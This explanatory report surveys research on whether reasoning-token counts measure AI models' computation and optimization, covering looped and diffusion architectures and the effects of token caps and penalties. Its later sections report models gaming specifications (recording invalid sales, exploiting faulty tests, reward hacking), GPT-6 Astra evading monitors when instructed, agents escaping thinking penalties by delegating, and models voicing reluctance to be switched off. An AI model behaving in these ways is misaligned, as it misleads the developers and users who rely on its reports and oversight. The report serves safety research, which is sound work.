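2. Four middle layers run repeatedly. In each loop they receive both the state from the previous loop and the output of the initial layers, which keeps the calculation tied to the text. The first loop starts from a random state.
3. Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The number of loops varied at random during Huginn's training, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation. Each token passes through 36 layers with 8 loops and 260 with 64 loops. A 1,000-token trace therefore uses about seven times as many layers at the higher setting, but its token count is the same. According to Geiping and colleagues, Huginn's performance can improve with more loops until it uses about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model.

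They tested Huginn at four settings with more and more loops. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Fewest loops | Second setting | Third setting | Most loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

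The last increase added less than a point on each of these benchmarks. Raschka reports that scores on school mathematics and coding kept improving with more loops after HellaSwag scores had mostly leveled off. Huginn can also stop looping on a token once its prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next. Even with that option on, a token whose prediction takes many loops to settle adds no more to the token count than one whose prediction settles at once.

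Experiments with small models show that loops can replace written steps. Shapiro modified Qwen2.5-0.5B so that the middle 12 of its 24 layers could run repeatedly. The task was to follow a chain of names. For example, if Ben passes an object to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, the object is with Kai after three passes. The model learned to follow one pass per loop, so its state represented Max after the first loop, Eve after the second and Kai after the third. Its accuracy stayed at 70 percent or more for chains of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times as long as the longest chains on which it was trained with step-by-step grading.

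Shapiro also trained a model of the same size to write out each step. This step-by-step model did as well as the looped model on chains of the lengths it was trained on, but solved only 2.5 percent of those longer than ten steps, compared with 53 percent for the looped model. Overall, the looped model scored 84 percent and the step-by-step model 72 percent. The looped model used fewer output tokens and answered 7.6 times as fast. Each of its tokens took more computation, since T loops take (1 + T)/2 times as much as an ordinary pass, or 6.5 times as much for 12 loops. Shapiro did not compare the total FLOPs of the two models.

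When the looped model ran for more loops than the problem required, it continued along the chain past the correct name, so more loops did not always give a better answer. Shapiro tried to train the model to choose its own number of loops, but this did not work.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained looped networks that generated no reasoning tokens and had fewer than a million parameters in their looped part. One task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Accuracy on this task stayed near chance until the number of loops matched the number of steps in the problem, then became nearly perfect. Accuracy rose more gradually on nested logic problems, and leveled off lower when the problems came as unstructured text. In networks without a gate that preserves part of the previous state, accuracy on graph problems beyond the training range varied from 62 to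 76 percent, depending only on the random seed.

Some of the benefit of looping comes from doing more computation per token. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes, controlled for this by comparing looped and standard models with about the same computation per token and the same number of parameters. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to predict text equally well, a modest advantage. Raschka also describes a 2025 study in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorized information almost unchanged. Storing more information took more distinct parameters.

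### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token but send a state along with it. The model picks a token in the usual way. A learned gate then combines that token with the state from the last layer, and the result becomes the next input:

next input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

The state is h, e is the list of numbers that represents the token, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The state therefore supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry is kept.

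The gate adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic of a forward pass, and each pass still produces one token, so the token count measures computation as well as it does in a standard transformer of the same size. The text becomes less informative, however, because the model can now carry intermediate results from one token to the next without writing them down.

This changes the opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps without readable text in between. Wang and colleagues note that the total number of sequential steps stays about the same, since a standard model also runs one pass after another. But each of those passes starts from readable tokens and the states of lower layers. In a full-bandwidth transformer, an unreadable chain could run through the whole trace, or all 52 million steps in the earlier 10,000-token example.

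Training is harder because each input depends on the state before it. Processing a text one token at a time would be slow, so Wang and colleagues make several passes over the whole text, each using the states from the previous pass as feedback. They use ordinary single passes for the first three quarters of training. When they then trained a model with at most two passes, it became unstable if the feedback continued for longer than in training. Using three passes in 3 percent of the training batches fixed this, and the model remained stable through 30 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues do not know exactly why three passes are enough.

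They compared models with 1 billion parameters after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. All had trained on 400 billion tokens of text, but the full-bandwidth model had used 1.5 times as much computation in that training. The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Standard transformer | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|
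| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (coding, three attempts) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| MBPP (coding, three attempts) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 |

Turning the feedback on improved all four scores with the same weights and almost the same computation per token. Running the prompt through the network a second time, with feedback, raised the GSM8K score further, to 73.1 percent. The second pass doubles the computation for processing the prompt but adds no output tokens.

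Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, the feedback also often shortened a model's solutions to MATH-500 problems. One would expect this if the states carried intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write down. After instruction tuning, the effect was "less pronounced" according to Wang and colleagues, while Raschka describes it as gone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples are responsible, because standard models had written them and spelled out every step. If so, the length of a trace partly reflects the style of the examples a model learned from, whatever its architecture allows.

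A later design passes on more than the final state. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that feeding back the state of a deep intermediate layer works better than feeding back that of the last layer. They then gave every layer access to the results of the deeper layers at the previous token. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 47.0 percent on 17 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 percent for a standard version, while using about 1.1 percent more arithmetic per token. The design predicted text better than a full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes they tried.

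### Text diffusion

Google's DiffusionGemma doesn't write from left to right. It drafts a block of 256 tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block several times. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe the process:

1. The canvas starts out filled with random tokens.
2. The network processes every position at once. Each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.
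3. The network produces probabilities for the token at each position. The software keeps tokens where the model is fairly certain and puts random ones back where it isn't.
4. Each position also passes a state to the next round, an average of the possible tokens weighted by their probabilities. A position that is undecided between "7" and "9" can therefore carry both.
5. The rounds continue until the predictions settle, usually after 12 to 16 rounds and at most after 48. The model then begins the next canvas.

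A finished canvas counts as 256 tokens, but the network processes 3,072 to 4,096 positions to produce it in 12 to 16 rounds. By the simple formula, this takes about as much arithmetic as Gemma 4, the standard model on which Google based DiffusionGemma, would use to write 3,072 to 4,096 tokens. Yet DiffusionGemma runs only 12 to 16 sequential passes, while Gemma 4 would need 256 for the same text. The token count therefore understates computation and overstates the number of sequential passes. It is also the same whether a canvas settles in 12 rounds or takes all 48, which requires four times the computation.

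The count leaves out every guess the model replaced along the way, and those guesses could in principle be candidates in a search. Engels and colleagues examined 800 responses to ordinary user prompts and found that the more likely guesses mostly matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one. They saw little sign of other reasoning between rounds.

The rounds form one long hidden calculation only if people can't read the intermediate states. Engels and colleagues put the opaque serial depth of Gemma 4 at no more than 21,235. For DiffusionGemma, the figure is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if the states are unreadable and the model uses all 48 rounds, but 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if the states are readable.

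To find out, they reduced each state to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, so most of what the model needs from one round to the next fits into a short list of tokens. The researchers caution that this result depends on how Google built and trained the model, which keeps its states close to the representations of actual tokens. Large-scale reinforcement learning could make the states harder to read.

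### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at maximum effort. Astra averaged 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and scored seven points higher. If token counts measured optimization, Astra would have optimized about a third as much as Fable to reach the same score on the main index.

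A few days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer. If so, token counts might understate how much computation Astra does. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The response included a statement by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and a promise of more details about the architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, does not mention looping. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but treats the report as unconfirmed.

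Pachocki's statement limits the number of layers multiplied by the number of loops, not the number of loops alone. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 has 100 layers. A model with 200 separate layers would be within a factor of two of that, as would a model that runs 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times. A network with as many layers as GPT-4 that looped dozens of times would exceed the limit.

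The statement also doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole response. A post on an online forum explained that this matters because some looped models save memory by letting different loops share the storage that attention reads from. If a model runs ten loops but has only five storage slots per token, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop of the next token can then read a result from the sixth loop of the previous token. This way, an unreadable chain could run through the whole response, as in a full-bandwidth transformer, even if each token had only a few loops. Huginn supports this kind of sharing, but there is no direct evidence that Astra uses it.

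### Long calculations without reasoning tokens

That post also reports a test of how many steps models can carry out without a reasoning trace. Each problem set four variables to small numbers, then changed them line by line, with instructions like "b = b - d" and "d = a + 1". The model had to reply with only the final value of one variable. The author checked that it had used no reasoning tokens, and estimated the number of steps at which each model succeeds half the time. Astra's number was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

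Astra could guess some results without doing every step. Division, for example, can leave few possible values, so a model may predict the answer from the last few lines. The author therefore made two more versions of the test, one that only swapped the values of variables and one that used addition, subtraction and the bitwise operation XOR, which can all produce any value. Every model did worse on these, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

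Even these versions may not measure purely sequential work. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network could combine swaps in pairs, as it can with sums, and finish 64 of them in six rounds. The XOR version is harder to shorten this way, and the author considers it the best test of sequential calculation.

As with Astra's time horizon, greater depth alone probably does not explain the results, since Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4 but managed seven times as many steps. Astra may have learned to fit more steps into the same layers, or to do more of the work in parallel. Its states might also pass from token to token, as in the forum author's argument. The benchmark does not show which explanation is right.

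### Looping, size or training

Looping would let Astra write less by doing more computation per token. A larger model would also need fewer tokens, just as Sol needs fewer than the cheaper Luna, and so would a model trained to make fewer mistakes or to stop sooner. The gap between Astra and Fable could come from any of these differences, because two companies built the models with different data and methods. If Astra did 2.9 times as many FLOPs per token as Fable, their total computation would be about the same, but neither company publishes the figures needed to check.

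Other results from Artificial Analysis suggest that looping is only part of the explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's. Looping hardly affected memorized information in the study that Raschka describes, so this gain more likely came from size or training. On GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable, and its rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. Astra may have saved tokens on these tasks partly by doing less of the work, which training can cause in any architecture.

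The result on the test without reasoning tokens fits looping better, because that test rewards sequential steps and requires little knowledge. But a standard model could also improve on it if it learned in training to use its layers more efficiently. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data, and thinks looping may have helped a little. Looped models had only a small advantage in *SMELT*, which is consistent with that view, though the study measured how well models predict text, not how many tokens they need to solve a problem.

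OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Raschka notes that OpenAI's system card, its technical report on the model's safety, links the decline in monitorability mostly to shorter and less informative traces. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. According to Kahn, several outside experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might adopt looping and take it further.

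Researchers could separate the effect of looping from the other effects by training models of the same size on the same data with different numbers of loops, then comparing how many tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy. To separate looping from depth, they would also need a standard model with as many layers as the looped model runs in total, counting repeats. Only OpenAI could do this with Astra's data and training methods.

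Outside researchers can study looping directly in open models. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index. Xiong and colleagues report that its middle layers run three times for each token, so anyone can include the extra passes when calculating its FLOPs. Changing the number of passes would be a less reliable test, because a model trained only with three may perform poorly with two or four. Huginn is better suited to that experiment because it was trained with varying numbers of loops, although it is a much weaker model.

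## What happens when token counts are capped or penalized

According to the fourth premise, capping the token count also limits how hard a model pushes toward an outcome. Developers can reduce the count in two ways. A cap ends the trace at run time and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model would otherwise have written more. A penalty lowers the reward for long traces during training, which changes the weights so that the model writes less without being cut off.

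*s1* (2025) scores methods of controlling length by how often they keep the number of thinking tokens within set limits. If the only limit is a maximum, a program that ends every trace at that maximum gets a perfect score. This score measures control over the token count, not the control over the outcome that the fourth premise requires.

### Shorter traces, same answers

Some reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", according to Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*. Their remedy, the adaptive length penalty, charges more for extra tokens on questions the model already solves. During training, the model attempts each question K times, and the reward for an attempt is

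reward = correct − β × N × max(p, 1/K)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, N is the length of the attempt, β is a small constant, and p is the share of the K attempts that were correct. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it never solves. Training compares attempts at the same question, so when all of them are correct, their rewards differ only because of length.

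Xiang and colleagues applied the penalty to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Its average token use fell by about half with no significant loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from easy problems. The original model used 2.4 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, while the penalized model used 5.4 times as many.

The token count halved, but the model solved about as many problems as before, so its optimization power over a fixed baseline hardly changed. The removed tokens may have been repeated checks that never affected the answer. Training may also have taught the network to do in one pass what it used to write out over several. Neither change makes the model pursue its goal more mildly. Mathematics problems are also a poor test of mildness, because a right answer can't be taken to a harmful extreme.

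Training a model with a token penalty can make a cap less restrictive. When Xiang and colleagues limited the original and penalized models to 1,024 tokens, the penalized model scored 40 percent higher on MATH-500, presumably because it finished more often. Anyone who had chosen that cap to restrain the original model would have to lower it after the training to get the same effect.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCtrl*, reached a similar result by having the model label each problem easy or hard before solving it. Training rewards a label that matches how often the model's attempts succeed. It also gives answers labeled easy a bonus for brevity:

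bonus = 1 − (1 − cos(πl/L)) / 2

Here l is the length of the answer, and L is the length of the longest attempt at the same problem. The bonus is close to 1 for a very short answer, 0.5 for an answer half as long as the longest, and 0 for the longest. Answers labeled hard get no bonus, so shortening them earns no extra reward.

Responses were up to 91 percent shorter, and accuracy was up to 10 percent higher, than with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When asked for the base-2 logarithm of 64, the model correctly answered 6 three times, using 252 and 386 tokens in two responses labeled easy and 1,144 in one labeled hard. The longest response reached the answer and then derived it again in other ways. Where accuracy rose as length fell, the model optimized more with fewer tokens.

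These penalties also differ from the one in Kinniment's argument, which is part of the agent's own goal and which the agent considers whenever it decides whether to keep thinking. A length penalty in training favors weights that produce short traces on the training problems. The resulting model may have learned to write briefly without learning to settle for a modest outcome.

### Escaping the penalty

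Penalizing an agent for thinking also gives it a reason to delegate its thinking to another program, or to a second agent that has no penalty. Delegating would score very well by the agent's own goal, because it brings the benefits of a long search without the penalty. This is hard to prevent, since the penalty would have to cover thinking by the agent's tools and successors but not ordinary thinking by people.

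Kinniment replies that even a penalty with this flaw offers some protection. At the first step, the agent has not yet delegated anything, so the penalty still applies to its thinking and it does best to take the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably settle on one of them before it finds a way to avoid the penalty by delegating.

Suppose an agent considers plans in random order and takes the first acceptable one. One plan in 1,000 is an escape, which is always acceptable. The chance that the agent picks an escape then depends on how many ordinary plans are acceptable:

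| Ordinary plans that are good enough | Chance of picking an escape |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The protection is therefore strong when the penalty on reasoning tokens is high or the task is easy, and weak when only a rare plan would succeed.

Kinniment also points out that the agent faces this choice again at every step. If the chance of escape stays at 0.2 percent per step, the chance of at least one escape is 18 percent after 100 steps and 86 percent after 1,000. A single complete escape is enough to return the agent to maximizing, because its thinking is no longer penalized. Keeping the total chance below 1 percent over 1,000 steps would require a chance of about one in 100,000 per step. Kinniment concludes that the agent would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps or some further safeguard.

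An agent that avoids part of the penalty may search a little harder at the next step, which makes it more likely to find a way around the rest. Kinniment warns that this feedback could suddenly turn a mild agent into a maximizing one after only a small change in the strength of the penalty.

For language models, the example's weakest assumption is that plans come in random order. Training determines which plans a model generates first. If training has rewarded a model for writing programs or calling on sub-agents, its first plan may be to delegate, and a penalty on further thinking would then give no protection.

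Kinniment's reply also depends on a penalty for each token, so it does not carry over well to a cap. Below the cap, more thinking is not penalized, as with the free tickets in the earlier example. The agent therefore has no reason to take the first good plan and can keep looking for an escape until it runs out of tokens.

### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes results worse, which should not happen if every extra token added optimization. In one, the model is told about an apple and an orange and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code.

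The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked for more or less reasoning, using instructions such as "think harder" and, for most models, a specific number of tokens. Second, they let the model choose its own length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4 did better with less reasoning. When it was asked for more, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent with the probability statements, and to about 80 percent with the code. With five probability statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest, but it showed no such decline when the researchers requested different lengths. R1's long answers were probably a symptom of confusion, in which case cutting them short would not have helped.

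Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Giving the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles, the model tended to work through the clues systematically in the shortest traces, while in the longest it often tried one hypothesis after another and questioned deductions it had already made. The long traces contained more search, which is consistent with the third premise, but they led to the right answer less often.

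Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On several standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Even so, the highest effort setting is not always best for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than max.

Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a cap improves the result. By Yudkowsky's formula, the cap then increases the model's optimization power.

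### Consistent and scattered errors

A model that steadily pursues a wrong goal should make the same kind of error each time, while a confused model should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask how models fail when they reason for longer. They divide a model's error over many attempts at the same question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

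Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results vary. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

On a coding test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a model that always fails has an error of 1, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that passes half the time has an error of 0.5, with 0.25 each from bias and variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

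The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, software engineering and attitudes relevant to safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning. Since those questions tend to be harder, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had similar average accuracy, but its errors were still substantially more incoherent, meaning that less of the error was consistent. This counts against the idea that models pursue a wrong goal more steadily when they reason for longer.

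Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. It also improved accuracy. A cap limits the budget, so this result is better evidence about caps than the comparison of long and short answers is. For most of these models, a tighter cap would probably make errors more frequent and slightly more incoherent.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the split at the median. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one could support several. Long attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, whatever the model's goals.

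A second critic, RobertM, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent by this definition, yet it would hardly ever go wrong. Similarly, in the coding test, a model that passes 90 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, higher than that of the model that passes half the time.

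One of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether a model sticks to a plan within one attempt. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no seriously flawed goals, and they worry that a flawed goal would produce consistent errors in more capable models. Their results therefore provide little evidence about optimization pressure on such a goal.

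### Misbehavior at different effort settings

A more direct test is to give a model a goal with a loophole and vary how much it reasons. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes two possibilities. If models exploit loopholes on impulse and their reasoning is mostly well-intentioned, more reasoning should make them reconsider. If they use reasoning to find and choose exploits, more reasoning should lead to more exploits.

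They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarize an article, but the file is empty and the grading program checks only the format. A third gives the model a programming problem in which one of the tests expects a wrong output.

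For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other models used their built-in settings. All six models exploited loopholes more often at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. OpenAI's models showed the largest effect.

The pattern was less regular within individual settings. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort led to fewer exploits. In the sales task, more reasoning led the Claude models to record invalid sales less often, but led o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to record them more often. Each of the two Claude models had its highest overall exploit rate, or tied its highest, with reasoning off. Cutting their reasoning budget from 16,000 tokens to 2,480 would reduce exploits somewhat, but cutting it to zero would increase them again.

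Training made a clearer difference than effort. In four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited loopholes 32 to 170 percent more often than the earlier version. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The increase was smallest in the only pair in which both versions had learned to write reasoning traces, but the additional training still led to more exploits there. Capping tokens at run time would not remove the effects of that training from the weights.

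Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, compared scores on a standard version of a coding benchmark with scores on a stricter one. Standard scores can include credit for finding known fixes instead of solving the problem. These are the percentages of tests that Claude Opus 4.8 passed:

| Effort setting | Standard version | Strict version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
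| Medium | 81.9 | 77.8 | 4.0 |
| High | 83.1 | 79.3 | 3.8 |
| Extra high | 88.9 | 80.7 | 8.2 |
| Max | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |

Between high and max effort, the standard score rose by 8.1 points but the strict score rose by only 2.8, so about two thirds of the apparent gain disappeared under stricter rules. Using high effort instead of max would more than halve the gap between the two scores, with little loss of real ability. Lowering effort further would not help, since the gap was slightly larger at low effort than at high. For Opus 4.7, the gap was 3.7 points at high effort, 5.1 at extra high and 4.3 at max, so it did not rise steadily. The effort setting also affects tool calls, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

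Limiting an agent's actions has a similar effect. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between a coding agent's measured score and the real quality of its work widened as the agent was allowed more steps. This resembles the overoptimization that occurs when a selector chooses among more answers, except that the agent does the additional work.

More effort can also lead agents to make bolder changes without breaking any rules. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on improving how AI systems learn. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm rose from 8 percent at the lowest effort setting to 64 percent at the highest. At low effort, agents mostly adjusted budgets, logging and optimization settings. In the only group of agents with the lowest setting, typical output grew from 11,000 tokens at that setting to 109,000 at the highest.

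The benchmark's analysis concludes that higher effort helped because agents attempted more ambitious changes, not because their attempts were better. This is some of the best support for the fourth premise, since agents made smaller changes at lower effort. But their work was also less reliable at lower effort. Of 19 failed submissions, 12 came from the two lowest settings and two from the two highest.

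### When more reasoning helps

Other experiments found that reasoning can restrain a model. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had models review company documents that contained ambiguous safety warnings. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the threshold for alerting the board. Some models were also told to maximize profit and reminded not to overlook serious risks. Across eight models, the profit instruction raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points.

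In a smaller follow-up, the instruction raised that share by about 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini at low and default effort, but by only 3 at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort setting. The follow-up had only ten trials per combination of conditions, and the paper calls the results preliminary. They suggest that o4-mini dismissed risks through a hasty judgment that longer reasoning could correct. If so, capping its reasoning would have made its behavior worse.

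How a model reasons also matters. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that turning reasoning on made four Qwen3 models more accurate but also increased misaligned responses. Misalignment also rose, by about 10 percent on average, when the researchers made models reason in ways that save effort, such as settling for partly following an instruction. Pressure to keep reasoning short could encourage such shortcuts.

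The effect of longer reasoning on answers about self-preservation also differs between models. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and stayed at about 71 or 72 percent for DeepSeek R1. Sonnet 4 often wrote that it was unsure whether its stated wish to continue was real, and the questions measured what models wrote, not what they would do. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

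Differences in training may explain some of these conflicting results. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared models trained on flawed rewards with models trained on harmless data. More reasoning increased the internal activity associated with reward hacking only in the models trained on flawed rewards. If this holds more widely, a cap would restrain a model that has learned to look for loopholes, but would mostly make a well-trained model less accurate and less likely to notice its mistakes.

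Developers can also tell a model directly not to exploit a loophole. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues prohibited the specific exploit available in each setting, the rate of exploits fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. In the sales task, the rate dropped almost to zero. Such an instruction doesn't limit how long the model can reason, but the developer has to know about the loophole in advance.
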